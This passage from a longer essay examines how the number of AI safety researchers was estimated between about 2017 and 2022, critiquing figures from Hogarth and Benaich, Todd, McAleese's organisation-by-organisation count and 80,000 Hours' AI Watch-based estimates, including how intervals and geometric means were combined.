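This gives 63 people, more than 50, but the team sizes are from a year or more after the count. The figure for OpenAI in particular must be too high. Hogarth and Benaich wrote that DeepMind had the largest alignment team, so if DeepMind's had about 20 people, OpenAI's had fewer. The total for the three companies is then less than about 55, which is close enough to "fewer than 50" given how rough the inputs are.

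The university groups could account for most of the rest. Hogarth and Benaich reported that 36% of the staff at "HCAI" worked on alignment. If they meant CHAI, and it had about 24 staff, as it did in 2022, that would be about nine people. A few more groups of that size would take the total for all seven organisations well past 50. Part-time researchers might also explain some of the difference, since only the summary specifies full-time work.

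Whichever explanation is right, neither figure bounds the size of the field. "Fewer than 100" is a maximum for only seven organisations, so it is compatible with any total for the whole field. It doesn't set a minimum either, because Hogarth and Benaich did not state one. In the online introduction to their *State of AI Report 2021*, they accept that the count "could not describe the whole safety field". The report also praises several smaller organisations that had recently begun work on alignment, including Redwood Research, which already had ten people.

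People described the 2021 figure more loosely as they repeated it. It originally covered seven organisations, some of them academic. The announcement of the next edition, State of AI Report (2022), set it beside an estimate of 300 safety researchers at large AI labs. In his 2023 essay, Hogarth applied it to "the core AGI labs". A reader who saw only the later versions would reasonably assume that the 2021 figure was for companies.

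Even at one company, the count depends on which people one includes. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gives about seven researchers on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, which would be under 2% of the company's staff. Larsen and Lifland counted 30 alignment researchers across the company. Both figures may be right, since a company can employ alignment researchers on several teams. In that case, counting only the scalable alignment team would miss about three-quarters of them.

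### Quick guesses

Several other figures had little or no method behind them. An article on the news site Vox, which a later estimator cited for 2020, put the number of people working full time on technical AI safety at about 50. That is possible under a strict definition, but it looks low compared with Leech's list. If Leech knew of 37 full-time researchers among forum authors alone, Vox's figure allows for only 13 others. Those 13 would have to include every full-time researcher at DeepMind, OpenAI, CHAI and elsewhere who didn't post on the forum or whom Leech didn't know to be full time.

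In a 2022 Twitter thread, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours argued against the idea that AI safety was saturated. He estimated that there were about ten groups with about ten researchers each, or 100 people, up from about 30 in 2017. He contrasted this with more than 100,000 people working on AI capabilities. By Larsen and Lifland's figures from the same year, DeepMind and OpenAI alone accounted for about half of his total. If Anthropic's technical staff all counted as safety researchers, the three companies would account for 85 to 90% of it.

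Todd soon replaced the figure. In a footnote to an introduction to effective altruism, he estimated that there were 300 technical researchers and said this was more likely to be too high than too low. He explained that the thread had been off the top of his head and had missed the last year of growth. The threefold increase between his estimates therefore came at least partly from thinking about the question for longer, and doesn't measure only the field's growth.

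Todd indicated that his estimate of 300 was more likely to be too high than too low, so he would have been more surprised by 400 than by 200. Most of the other guesses came with no indication of which way they might be wrong, so it is hard to know whether each was a central estimate, a minimum or a number that felt safe to print.

Two forum posts from 2022 fall between Todd's figures. One, on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research is discussed, put the number working full time on technical AI safety at about 150. The other, by tlevin, gave a range of 100 to 200. The first draft of tlevin's post had said "under 1,000", and many readers had replied that this was far too high. The number was almost certainly below 1,000, so they presumably meant that the figure gave a misleading impression. The published range was narrower and more informative, but also more likely to be wrong, as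 Leech's objection soon showed.

Because of the revision, tlevin's range also partly reflects what his early readers believed, and they had probably seen the figures already in circulation. A commenter in another discussion gave the same 100 to 200 as the latest estimates they had heard, but said they had no good reference. They noted that the range was compatible with Hogarth and Benaich's count, which left out independent researchers and smaller organisations and was some months old. This check was sensible but gave the range very little support, because a count of fewer than 100 at seven organisations would have been just as compatible with a total of 90 or 400.

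The estimates of 300 can also look more independent than they are. Todd and the organisation-by-organisation count of September 2022 both arrived at 300 technical researchers, and Todd remarked on seeing the count that the two seemed pretty close. If he had worked his number out separately, the agreement is mild evidence for both. Later uses of 300 add no further evidence. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* took the figure from what it called a recent post, judged it plausible "if we're counting generously", and divided at least 100,000 machine-learning researchers by it to get a ratio of roughly 300 to 1. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* took its 300 for 2022 directly from the September count.

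Excluding repeats, few of these figures rest on new research. Leech checked names on a forum, and Hogarth and Benaich investigated seven organisations. Most of the guesses are better treated as records of what informed people thought at the time. They are useful because someone who knows many researchers may have a decent sense of the total, but five guesses that share a source should count about as much as one.

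### Surveys

Surveys of AI safety researchers look like a promising source because the organizers have to decide whom to invite. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. He invited about 117 people, and 44 answered. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey on scenarios for such a catastrophe in the same year. They had invited 135 researchers, and 75 answered.

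These numbers fall in the same range as many of the guesses, but Bensinger and the other organisers wanted informed opinions about risk and were not trying to find everyone in the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett invited governance researchers as well as technical ones, and a person could receive either survey's invitation without working on AI full time. The organisers might also have missed a junior engineer doing technical safety work full time at a company.

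An invitation list names some of the people whom somebody knowledgeable considered part of the field, so it can show that an estimate is far too low. For example, if most of Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's 135 invitees had been full-time technical researchers, Vox's figure of 50 could not have been right. To get a minimum count from the list, one would have to remove the governance researchers and those who worked part time. The number of responses is no better as a minimum, since people who weren't full-time technical researchers could also respond. Adding the two invitation lists together would be worse still, because many people probably received both invitations.

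Surveys of broader groups can lead to overcounts of safety researchers. Hogarth and Benaich reported on a survey by a team from Cornell, Oxford and the University of Pennsylvania, who questioned 524 researchers with papers at leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 68% thought AI safety should have a higher priority, up from 49% in a 2016 survey. That is about 356 people, more than almost every estimate of the entire field. But the team defined AI safety broadly, as the effort to deploy AI without harming humanity, and people can want more of this work without doing any of it.

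By another estimate, the effective altruism movement had about 2,000 "highly engaged" members in 2021, of whom 450 were working on AI safety. Both numbers are round, which suggests that somebody estimated the movement's size and multiplied it by a share, here 22.5%. Leech used similar reasoning for one of his models in 2020. He started with everyone in effective altruism and filtered them by their interest in AI risk, whether they worked on it directly and how much of their time they spent on it.

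Only some of these filters were applied to the 450 figure. "Working on AI safety" may include people in policy, operations, grant-making and recruitment. Suppose that half of the 450 did technical research, as Leech had guessed for the field, and that they gave it two-thirds of their time on average. The total would be 150 FTE (450 × 0.5 × 0.67). If three-quarters did technical work, nearly all of them full time, the total would be over 300. Neither pair of assumptions is obviously wrong, so the 450 figure is consistent with nearly every guess from 2021 and 2022.

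The true number could also be higher, because the estimate leaves out researchers with no strong attachment to effective altruism. Larks's review had included some who were neither in the movement nor close to it, and companies could hire engineers for their safety teams who had no connection to it.

### Funders and the budget check

Grant-makers were well placed to count researchers, because grant applications usually state whom the money would pay. But a September 2022 round-up of seven earlier estimates included none from a funder. Its sources were career advisers, forum posts, a presentation, a journalist and the figures for effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, the FTX Future Fund and Founders Pledge all gave or directed money to the field, or advised others who did, but other estimators were not using figures from any of them.

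Spending gives a rough check on the headcounts. If a field spends B dollars a year and each full-time researcher costs c dollars a year, including overheads, the field can support at most N = B/c researchers.

For B, Leech quoted Seb Farquhar's 2018 total of $9.09 million, which left out people who worked on topics such as auditing and transparency for other reasons. Leech also quoted a 2019 statement by 80,000 Hours that less than $50 million a year went to AI safety or to work aimed specifically at global catastrophic biological risks.

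The cost per researcher is harder to find, but the budget of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford is a rough guide. At the end of 2021 the Centre had about $3.5 million, which it expected to last two to three years, so it planned to spend $1.2 million to $1.75 million a year. It had about ten researchers in 2022, which implies roughly $120,000 to $175,000 a year for each. Technical researchers could cost much more, given the salaries at the Alignment Research Center and the computing power needed for machine-learning experiments, so the table also includes a higher cost of $300,000.

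| Annual spending | At $120,000 each | At $175,000 each | At $300,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.09 million (Farquhar, 2018) | 76 | 52 | 30 |
| $50 million (80,000 Hours, 2019; an upper limit that includes biological risks) | 417 | 286 | 167 |

Farquhar's total implies between 30 and 76 people, which fits the early headcounts well. Todd's figure of about 30 for 2017 is at the bottom of that range, and the whole range is consistent with "fewer than 100". If the total is even roughly complete, the field did not have several hundred full-time researchers at that time.

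The 2019 figure is much less helpful because it is an upper limit and an unknown part of the money went to biology. If AI safety received half of the full $50 million, the range would be 83 to 208 researchers, and if it received a fifth, 33 to 83. Nearly every estimate for 2019 or 2020 falls within these ranges, so the check doesn't help us choose between Vox's 50 and the roughly 150 technical researchers implied by Leech's headcount.

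Like lists of names, estimates based on budgets also depend on knowing which organisations to include, and they require knowing how much each one spends. FHI, for example, could not share its financial information at the end of 2021, apparently because its university had barred it from fundraising. An outsider could not separate the salaries of DeepMind's safety team from the company's other costs without first knowing how many people were on the team.

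## Counting organisation by organisation: McAleese's 2022 estimate

In September 2022, Stephen McAleese published a table on the Effective Altruism Forum listing organisations that did technical AI safety research. He estimated the number of full-time technical researchers at each and added them up to get 277, which he rounded to 300. Because the table gives a separate estimate for each organisation, readers can dispute one number without rejecting the rest, and several did.

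### From staff pages to a total

McAleese ranked his sources from most to least reliable: web pages listing an organisation's researchers, answers from people who worked there, the names of authors on its publications, and LinkedIn's figures for total staff. For DeepMind, he automatically collected the papers that carried a safety tag and counted their distinct authors. For OpenAI, he picked out the safety publications by hand.

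Each row has a central estimate, low and high values that he labelled a 95% interval, and a rating of his confidence.

| Row | Low | Central | High | McAleese's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 15 | 80 | 150 | Medium |
| CHAI | 5 | 25 | 50 | Medium |
| DeepMind | 5 | 20 | 60 | Medium |
| OpenAI | 5 | 20 | 50 | Medium |
| Anthropic | 5 | 15 | 40 | Low |
| Redwood Research | 10 | 12 | 20 | High |
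| 16 smaller rows together | 54 | 105 | 188 | High for 11, medium for 5 |
| Published total | 99 | 277 | 558 | |

The CHAI row shows how much judgement it takes to count researchers from a staff page. McAleese found 2 researchers, 6 research fellows, 21 graduate students and 11 interns there, or 40 people. A reader who went through the researchers and fellows thought that perhaps six, including Stuart Russell, did anything recognisable as alignment research. McAleese had started with 30 and settled on 25, a compromise that doesn't correspond to any particular group on the page. He explained that he wanted to be conservative, doubted all 40 worked full time at the centre, and had probably counted some of them elsewhere in the table.

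McAleese's best sources covered mostly small organisations. The rows he rated "high" contain 86 people, or 31% of the total. Nearly all the rest are in rows he rated "medium", including the four largest.

He also had to decide which organisations were technical. He first listed GoodAI, a research company, with the governance groups, then moved it to the technical group after a reader pointed out that its research roadmap didn't mention policy or governance. The move added ten people to the technical total.

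### The 80 people in the "Other" row

The largest row, "Other", accounts for 29% of the total, more than DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic combined. To compile it, McAleese looked up each person who had posted on the Alignment Forum in roughly the previous six months and left out those who worked at an organisation with its own row. This replaced an earlier figure that had counted some people twice.

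The row covers independent researchers such as John Wentworth, participants in the training programmes SERI MATS and Refine, and master's and PhD students studying AI safety, such as Marius Hobbhahn. Some, like the summer trainees, may have been in the field for only a few months.

McAleese's own analysis of the forum allows a rough check. By his figures, about 80 people had posted exactly once in six months, which implies about 115 authors in all under the version of Lotka's law that he fitted. If 80 of those 115 (a separate figure from the 80 who posted once) worked at none of the listed organisations, then those organisations, with nearly 200 researchers by his count, supplied only about 35 of the forum's recent authors. That is possible, because many researchers at companies and universities publish at conferences instead.

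It is harder to know whether the 80 worked full time. Most of the forum's authors had posted only once in the period, and the same may well be true of the people in "Other". Someone who posts once in six months could be a full-time researcher or could have a different job and do research in their spare time. McAleese looked into each person but did not explain how he determined the time they spent on research. His low value of 15 suggests that he took the possibility of a large overcount seriously.

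### What the range of 99 to 558 assumes

McAleese got the range of 99 to 558 by adding up all the low values and then all the high values. The true total would be near either figure only if nearly every row's true value were near the corresponding end of its interval. He was therefore assuming, perhaps unintentionally, that his errors all ran in the same direction.

For example, DeepMind's high value is 40 above its central estimate and OpenAI's is 30 above, so adding the high values gives 110 people, 70 above the combined central estimate of 40. But if McAleese overlooked some researchers at DeepMind, that alone is no reason to think he overlooked some at OpenAI. He might just as easily have counted too many there, and the errors would partly cancel.

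When errors are independent, the usual approximation is to add the squares of the distances and take the square root. Here that gives √(40² + 30²) = 50, so the upper bound for the pair is 90 rather than 110. Doing the same for all 22 rows, separately for the distances below and above the central estimates, gives a range of about 200 to 375, well under half as wide as the published one. The calculation is crude because most rows extend further above the central estimate than below it, which would push the true range up a little.

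Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from "Other". If McAleese had known that this row was exactly 80, the range would shrink to about 240 to 345. If he had instead known the exact sizes of all 21 named groups but not "Other", it would shrink less, to about 210 to 345. One reader told him that a better estimate of independent researchers seemed both important and feasible, and these ranges support that advice.

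All of this depends on the errors being independent. Errors with a common cause, such as a disagreement over who counts as a researcher, don't cancel. Larsen and Lifland described David Krueger's group as an academic lab with seven students. McAleese also gave it seven people, with an interval of 5 to 10 and high confidence. An estimator who excludes everyone still in training, as Benjamin Hilton's rules for 80,000 Hours might require, would count perhaps one person there, far below McAleese's low value. The same rule would also remove most members of Jacob Steinhardt's and Sam Bowman's labs, CHAI's graduate students and interns, and the students and trainees in "Other", so all of those rows would fall together.

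A range of 200 to 375 is probably a better guide than 99 to 558 if one accepts McAleese's definition. The wider range may be closer to the truth for someone unsure about the definition, although its width comes from how the numbers were added, not from any analysis of definitions.

Neither range accounts for organisations without a row. McAleese deleted his entries for Google Brain and Meta because he had very little information about them. This has the same effect on the total as being certain that nobody at either company does safety research. A row with a low estimate of 0 and a high estimate of 10 would have reflected his uncertainty better.

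### Safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic

The rows for the three companies are the easiest to compare with other sources, and for two of the companies the sources' figures differ by a factor of two or more.

| Company | McAleese | Larsen and Lifland | Another figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 20 (5–60) | 20–25 FTE on two alignment teams | About 20, if 2% of 1,000 staff worked on alignment |
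| OpenAI | 20 (5–50) | 30 alignment researchers | 5–10 on the scalable alignment team |
| Anthropic | 15 (5–40) | About 35 technical staff | About 15, if 42% of the 35 worked on alignment |

The percentages are the 2021 shares from Benaich and Hogarth.

Counting team members and counting paper authors gave similar totals for DeepMind, probably because it had alignment teams with a recognisable membership and tagged its safety papers.

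The figure of 30 for OpenAI comes from Jacob Hilton, an employee (not the Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours). His post *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) loosely sorted the company's researchers into 100 on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. The chief executive, Sam Altman, and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, reviewed a draft. Larsen and Lifland published the same 100 and 30 four days later and linked to Hilton's post, so they almost certainly took the numbers from him, and the two sources should count as one.

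Jacob Hilton described two kinds of alignment work at OpenAI. Practical alignment meant making the models OpenAI sold behave as well as possible, and scalable alignment meant finding methods for models too capable for people to supervise. According to a later comment under McAleese's post, the scalable alignment team probably had 5 to 10 people before OpenAI formed a larger group, Superalignment, in 2023. That range is consistent with the figure of about seven in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. McAleese's estimate of 20 lies between the size of that team and the estimate of 30 for the whole company.

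The right number depends on how many of the 30 people were doing AI safety research in McAleese's sense, meaning work to reduce existential risk. Jacob Hilton had the impression, which he said was not based on survey data, that only a minority of OpenAI's employees had joined mainly to reduce existential risk from AI. He thought this was a substantial motive for a larger proportion of those who had joined for safety roles, but he did not suggest that it was for all of them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had also recently begun to spend half his time on safety, so he adds 0.5 to a careful FTE count and either 0 or 1 to a count of authors.

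One researcher, who worked on the theory of agents, thought that 30 was probably too high. He regarded training models on human feedback as capabilities work, and suspected that the people doing it paid only lip service to alignment. Someone who had talked to the team behind WebGPT, one such project, replied that its members had asked early on whether the research might do significant harm, and would probably not have gone ahead if the arguments had convinced them. The critic then withdrew his accusation and apologised, although he still believed that the work made alignment harder. By his own test, the team now belonged in the count, though its work had not changed.

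OpenAI's earlier team sizes don't resolve the question. At the end of 2020, its main alignment group had seven members, excluding the people working on interpretability. That figure can't be compared with the 30 of August 2022 to measure growth, because the 30 covered a loose category across the whole company rather than one team. In March 2026, Jacob Hilton added a note to his post warning that many of its claims no longer held and that OpenAI and its leaders tended to make misleading statements. The note did not single out the headcounts, which remain the most direct evidence for 2022.

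The gap at Anthropic is larger, 15 against 35. Anthropic's is also the only technical row for which McAleese rated his confidence as low, and Larsen and Lifland marked their own number as uncertain. Their 35 is a count of technical staff, and they did not estimate how many worked on safety. The company's research included interpretability, the study of scaling laws, and training a language model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Larsen thought that the last of these did not address the core problems of alignment. Applying the 42% share to the 35 gives McAleese's 15, so the difference may lie entirely in how the two estimates classify the same staff.

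A wider comparison supports this reading. Larsen and Lifland gave usable numbers for 15 of McAleese's rows. If we take the midpoints of their ranges and, for the Future of Humanity Institute, count only the three people in its group on AI incentives, their figures add up to about 198, against 165 for McAleese. The gap comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Conjecture, a new firm to which they gave about 20 FTE and McAleese gave 10. On the other 12 rows, their total is 113 and his is 120. This close match makes the figures for small nonprofits and university labs more credible, though both sides probably read many of the same staff pages and could have made the same mistakes.

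The disputed rows have a modest effect on the overall total. Using the highest figures in the table for all three companies (25, 30 and 35) would raise McAleese's 277 to 312, while using 5 for OpenAI and leaving the others alone would lower it to 262. The effect is much larger for the companies themselves, whose combined total could be anywhere from 40 to 90. McAleese's three rows add up to 55, compared with the "fewer than 50" that Benaich and Hogarth reported for the major labs in 2021, but there is too much disagreement about whom to include to infer growth from those two numbers.

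### Rounding to 300, or to 100

McAleese rounded all three of his totals up, from 277 to 300 technical researchers, from 86 to 100 governance and other non-technical researchers, and from 363 to 400 combined. The first rounding added 23 people, more than he had counted at DeepMind. Alongside the rounded figures, he warned that he had probably left out some groups and that the true numbers could be higher, which may be why he rounded up.

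At the end of the post, McAleese wrote that, "to be conservative", the correct order of magnitude for full-time AI safety researchers was around 100, and that he expected it to reach 1,000 in a few years. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 100 and 1,000 is about 316. His technical total of 277 is closer to 100, but the combined total of 363, which his sentence seems to refer to, is closer to 1,000. That may be why he called 100 conservative.

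The 100 was not a competing estimate of the headcount, and quoting it as one would give a number almost two-thirds below McAleese's central figure for technical researchers. Its closeness to 99, the bottom of his range, is a coincidence.

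## How 80,000 Hours arrived at 300 and then 400

80,000 Hours published two estimates of the AI safety workforce in 2022, both by Benjamin Hilton. His August estimate, which came only from the AI Watch database, was 300 people, about 200 of them in technical research. His December estimate was 400 people, about 300 of them technical. It was the average of three estimates, one of which also used AI Watch.

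### The AI Watch database

Issa Rice began building AI Watch in October 2017 to track people and organisations connected with AI safety. Each record has a name, an organisation and a job title, and can also include start and end dates, links to evidence, the type of work and whether the job is full time. A record describes one position, so a person can have several. Andrew Critch has two at Encultured AI because he worked there part time from December 2021 and full time from March 2022. Rice also lists him at five other organisations.

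Rice and a few helpers enter AI Watch's data by hand. The instructions for contributors are to look at archived team pages, LinkedIn, blog posts and Facebook, then type what they find into a text file.

Rice wrote that there were "no firm criteria" for inclusion. A person could qualify with a paper, a blog post, a flowchart or a substantial comment on someone else's post. Rice included office managers at safety organisations but left out funders, hoping that another website would cover them. For organisations trying to build artificial general intelligence, Rice tried to add only the safety staff, but added everyone when it was impossible to tell who worked on safety.

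That last rule greatly affects any total. A June 2024 copy of the database lists 363 people under OpenAI and 170 under Anthropic, together about a quarter of all the names listed under organisations. It lists another 170 under the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group in Washington. The list for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, includes the actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman.

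If contributors had filled in the type of work, an estimator could have selected the technical researchers directly. But in the 2024 copy only 49 of 9,061 positions had the label "technical research", and nearly 99% had no label for the subject of the work. (The 9,061 probably include many jobs outside AI safety, since AI Watch shares its data with a broader site called Org Watch.)

Leech's raw count of 778 people in 2020 included managers, writers and general company staff as well as researchers. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, he noted that it also included people who worked on existential risk in general and people who were no longer active, and that the list's last big update was in 2018. Anyone estimating the number of researchers from such a list has to decide what fraction of each organisation's people to count.

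### The first estimate

For his 80,000 Hours profile of AI risk, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), Hilton estimated how many people worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI. He went through the organisations in AI Watch and estimated the proportion of each one's listed employees who did this work. The total was about 300 people, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,500. He thought that about two-thirds did technical research and the others did strategy research, policy research or advocacy. The estimate took him three to four hours.

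Hilton used his judgement to set the proportions, considering, among other things, whether a research agenda seemed to be about AI safety in particular. On a long staff list, a small change in the proportion can make a large difference to the count. If a company has 300 listed employees, raising the safety share from 10% to 15% adds 15 people, more than MIRI's entire research staff in 2022 by Larsen and Lifland's figures. This may be partly why the top of Hilton's interval was 15 times the bottom.

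Some readers thought 300 was surprisingly low. Hilton replied that his definition was strict and that he wouldn't count even the time he had spent writing the profile. He was less sure whether to count operations staff at safety organisations, but he thought the errors in the data were much larger than such ambiguities.

He also compared the figure with the size of the effective altruism movement, because he thought nearly everyone he was counting belonged to it. He guessed that the movement had up to 10,000 engaged members, of whom 1,000 to 2,000 focused on existential risk or the long-term future. He said 10% of these people seemed a high proportion to be working full time on AI. But 300 is 15 to 30% of 1,000 to 2,000, so his figures make the estimate look less low than he suggested. The size of the movement was also a guess, so the comparison does little to confirm the estimate of 300.

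### Three new estimates

On 19 December 2022, 80,000 Hours raised its estimate from 300 to 400. Hilton explained the change the following month in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023). The revision took about two days. He made three separate estimates of full-time equivalents (FTE), each divided into technical work and governance.

For the first, he went back to AI Watch. This time he looked at how many staff it listed for each organisation in total, how many it listed for 2022 and how many of them were researchers. He then judged how many FTE worked directly on existential risk.

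For the second, he adapted Leech's model of the academic contribution. He divided Leech's organisations between technical work and governance, and changed the proportion of academic computer science that counted to fit his narrower definition. He also added an estimate for relevant academic work outside computer science.

The third was McAleese's organisation-by-organisation count, with minor changes to how it classified organisations. Those changes lowered the technical total from 277 to 267.

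The table gives Hilton's results, with 90% intervals in brackets. The totals, shares and geometric means follow from his figures.

| Method | Technical FTE | Governance FTE | Total | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 | 56% |
| Adapted Leech model | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 | 85% |
| Adapted McAleese count | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 | 77% |
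| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 | 419 | 74% |

80,000 Hours published an estimate of about 400 people, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000, and said that about three-quarters of them worked on technical research.

AI Watch and McAleese's count give almost identical totals, 347 and 348, but this agreement is partly luck, because AI Watch gave 71 fewer technical researchers and 70 more people in governance. Their technical counts differ by more than a third.

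### Why Hilton used a geometric mean

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. For the technical estimates, it is

(196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312

and for governance it is

(151 × 100 × 81)^(1/3) ≈ 107

The geometric mean suits estimates that are as likely to be half the true value as double it. If one person estimates that a field has 100 researchers and another estimates 400, the arithmetic mean is 250, which is 2.5 times the low estimate, while the high estimate is only 1.6 times the mean. The geometric mean is 200, which is double the low estimate and half the high one.

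Hilton's assumption that the distributions were approximately lognormal fits the choice of the geometric mean. A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm has a normal, bell-shaped distribution, so its errors are symmetrical when expressed as ratios. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean.

The geometric mean also suits the way 80,000 Hours used the number. The organisation's neglectedness score depends on the logarithm of the number of people, so averaging the scores for the three estimates gives the same result as scoring their geometric mean.

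There is also a reasonable case for using the arithmetic mean. If exactly one of the three methods is right, and each is equally likely to be, the arithmetic mean is the expected number of researchers. It gives about 348 technical researchers and 111 people in governance, or roughly 460 in total. The high figure from Leech's model has more influence on this average.

Several other choices would also have been defensible:

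| How to combine the technical estimates | Result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 348 |
| Geometric mean, as Hilton did | 312 |
| Geometric mean of the middles of the intervals | 288 |
| Geometric mean, with more weight on narrower intervals | 276 |
| Geometric mean without Leech's model | 229 |

Hilton's figures are slightly inconsistent. He called his central figures means, and the mean of a lognormal distribution is always higher than its median because a few very high possibilities pull it up. But if the AI Watch estimate were exactly lognormal, its interval of 76 to 536 would imply a median of about 202 (√(76 × 536)), which is higher than the stated mean of 196. The distributions were evidently only roughly lognormal. The third row uses the implied medians of all three estimates, which lowers the answer by about 8%.

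The fourth row weights each estimate by the inverse of the variance of its logarithm, a common way to combine measurements of different precision. Hilton weighted all three equally, although the top of the interval for Leech's model is about 15 times the bottom, compared with five times for McAleese's count. Equal weights are defensible if one doesn't trust the intervals enough to base the weights on them.

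Leaving out Leech's model changes the estimate more than any of these choices. With only AI Watch and McAleese's count, the technical figure falls to 229 and the combined total to about 339. The adapted model covers academics whom the other two methods mostly leave out, so it is partly an estimate of a different quantity. The true figure could be nearer 580 if those academics were working directly on existential risk, and nearer 229 if they weren't. The average of 312 is a compromise between two definitions of who counts as a technical safety researcher, so more data about the same organisations would not make it more accurate.

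### How independent the estimates were

Hilton's three estimates shared much of their evidence, so their agreement is less convincing than if each had used different evidence. All three include the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Future of Humanity Institute, for instance. McAleese and the contributors to AI Watch both used staff pages and LinkedIn, so an outdated staff page could have misled both.

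McAleese also knew about Hilton's first estimate, since *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) lists the 300 from 80,000 Hours among earlier figures and notes that it came from AI Watch. He built his own total of 300 from separate rows, and it covered only technical researchers. But an estimator whose total is close to a published number has less reason to look for mistakes.

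Hilton's judgement was probably the most important factor the three estimates had in common. He decided which work counted as direct in the AI Watch estimate, then adjusted Leech's fractions and McAleese's categories to match. If his idea of direct work was too narrow, all three would tend to be too low, and averaging them would not correct the error.

The amount of overlap affects how wide the combined interval should be. Assume that each technical estimate is lognormal. A 90% interval then extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the middle on the logarithmic scale, or 3.29 from end to end, so the standard deviation of each estimate is

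s = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29

This gives 0.59 for AI Watch, 0.82 for Leech's model and 0.49 for McAleese's count. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the average is

√(0.59² + 0.82² + 0.49²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.37

If the errors are fully dependent, so that all three estimates are too high or too low together, nothing cancels and the standard deviation is just the average of the three:

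(0.59 + 0.82 + 0.49) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.63

Multiplying by 1.645 and converting back from logarithms gives the factor by which the true number might differ from 312, which is about 1.85 if the errors are independent and 2.84 if they are fully dependent.

| Assumption about errors | 90% interval for technical FTE |
|---|---|
| Independent | about 170 to 580 |
| Fully dependent | about 110 to 890 |

The right interval should lie somewhere between these two. The methods aren't independent, because they share organisations and judgements, but Leech's academic fractions are largely unrelated to the staff lists in AI Watch.

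Hilton didn't explain how he allowed for dependence when he combined the intervals. The same calculation for technical work and governance together gives about 260 to 700 if all the errors are independent and about 150 to 1,150 if they all move together. His published interval of 200 to 1,000 falls between these two ranges, which seems sensible. He also meant it to cover disagreement about definitions, which could explain some of the extra width.

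One input, the interval of 110 to 552 for McAleese's count, was probably too wide. It is very close to McAleese's own range of 99 to 558, which assumed that his errors all ran in the same direction. McAleese also gave 95% intervals for his rows, whereas Hilton described the adapted interval as 90%.

### An increase without new researchers

The earlier version of the profile implies 200 technical researchers (two-thirds of 300), and the version less than four months later implies 300 (three-quarters of 400). Hilton warned against reading this 50% increase as growth in the field. He said the change reflected what he hoped was a better estimate, not a notable change in the number of researchers.

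His figures support him. When he went back to AI Watch in December, it gave 196 technical FTE, almost exactly the 200 implied by his first estimate from the same database. Averaging that with McAleese's count raises the figure to 229, and adding Leech's model raises it to 312. The whole increase in the technical figure therefore came from bringing in the other two methods. (The AI Watch figure for governance did rise, from about 100 to 151, but Hilton had used more of the database's information the second time, and the combined governance figure ended up at 107.)

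Hilton's August profile described the 300 as people, but his explanation of the revision described the same 300 as full-time equivalents (FTE). He had wanted to count only direct work from the start, so he may have just been clarifying the label. The inconsistency still makes the first figure harder to compare with headcounts from other sources.

Faulty memories can make such comparisons less reliable. In a later comment on Todd's newsletter, a reader recalled that 80,000 Hours "used to say 200 people" and thought this was from around 2021. The reader may have been remembering the technical part of the August 2022 estimate. Anyone who relied on this comment and compared it with the later 400 would infer that the field had doubled in about a year.

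### Why he stopped at two days

Hilton had doubted that further work on the estimate would affect anyone's decision. His revision is a good test of this, because it took several times as long as the original and raised the total by a third, from 300 to 400 people. That increase lowers the neglectedness score on the 80,000 Hours scale from about 7.05 to 6.80. Hilton still considered the field highly neglected.

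He also thought that more time would not remove the main sources of error, because the gaps in the data were hard to fill and decisions about what counted as direct work would still be subjective. He expected mistakes in his individual judgements and calculations, but hoped that they would roughly cancel out, as they often do in quick estimates built from many uncertain parts. That is plausible for guesses about separate organisations, but less so for errors in his definition of direct work, which he applied to all of them.

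One reader of the revised estimate asked how many people should be working on the problem, since the profile didn't indicate whether 80,000 Hours wanted 500 or 500,000. Someone replied that a few thousand FTE seemed the minimum, based on the resources that had gone into similar problems. The difference between 300 and 400 hardly matters against that target, because both are far too low.

80,000 Hours has continued to give rough figures. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* puts the number of people focused on the most important challenges from AI at "only a few thousand", but this covers more kinds of work than Hilton's estimates did. Replying to the reader who remembered 200, Todd wrote that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer, still unpublished estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good prediction record. He was fairly confident that the number working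 on misalignment was in the thousands, not the tens of thousands.

### People in supporting roles

In addition to the 400, Hilton estimated that about 800 people worked in "complementary" roles. He again used AI Watch, choosing relevant organisations with enough data about their researchers. He calculated the ratio of researchers to all staff at each organisation in 2022, then used the average ratio to estimate the number of support staff across the field.

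The estimate is very sensitive to that average. If 419 direct workers make up 35% of all staff, there are about 780 other staff, close to Hilton's mean of 770. At 50% there would be 419, and at 25% 1,257. Averaging the ratios also gives a nonprofit with four staff the same weight as a company with hundreds.

Hilton's 90% interval for these support roles ran from 2 to 2,357 people. Two people are too few to run the offices and finances of dozens of organisations. The lower end probably comes from treating the ratio as normally distributed with a large spread, which allows values close to 100% and therefore almost no support staff. The upper end depends on which organisations he considered relevant. At a company like OpenAI, most people who aren't safety researchers build or sell products, so counting them as support for safety research would inflate the total.

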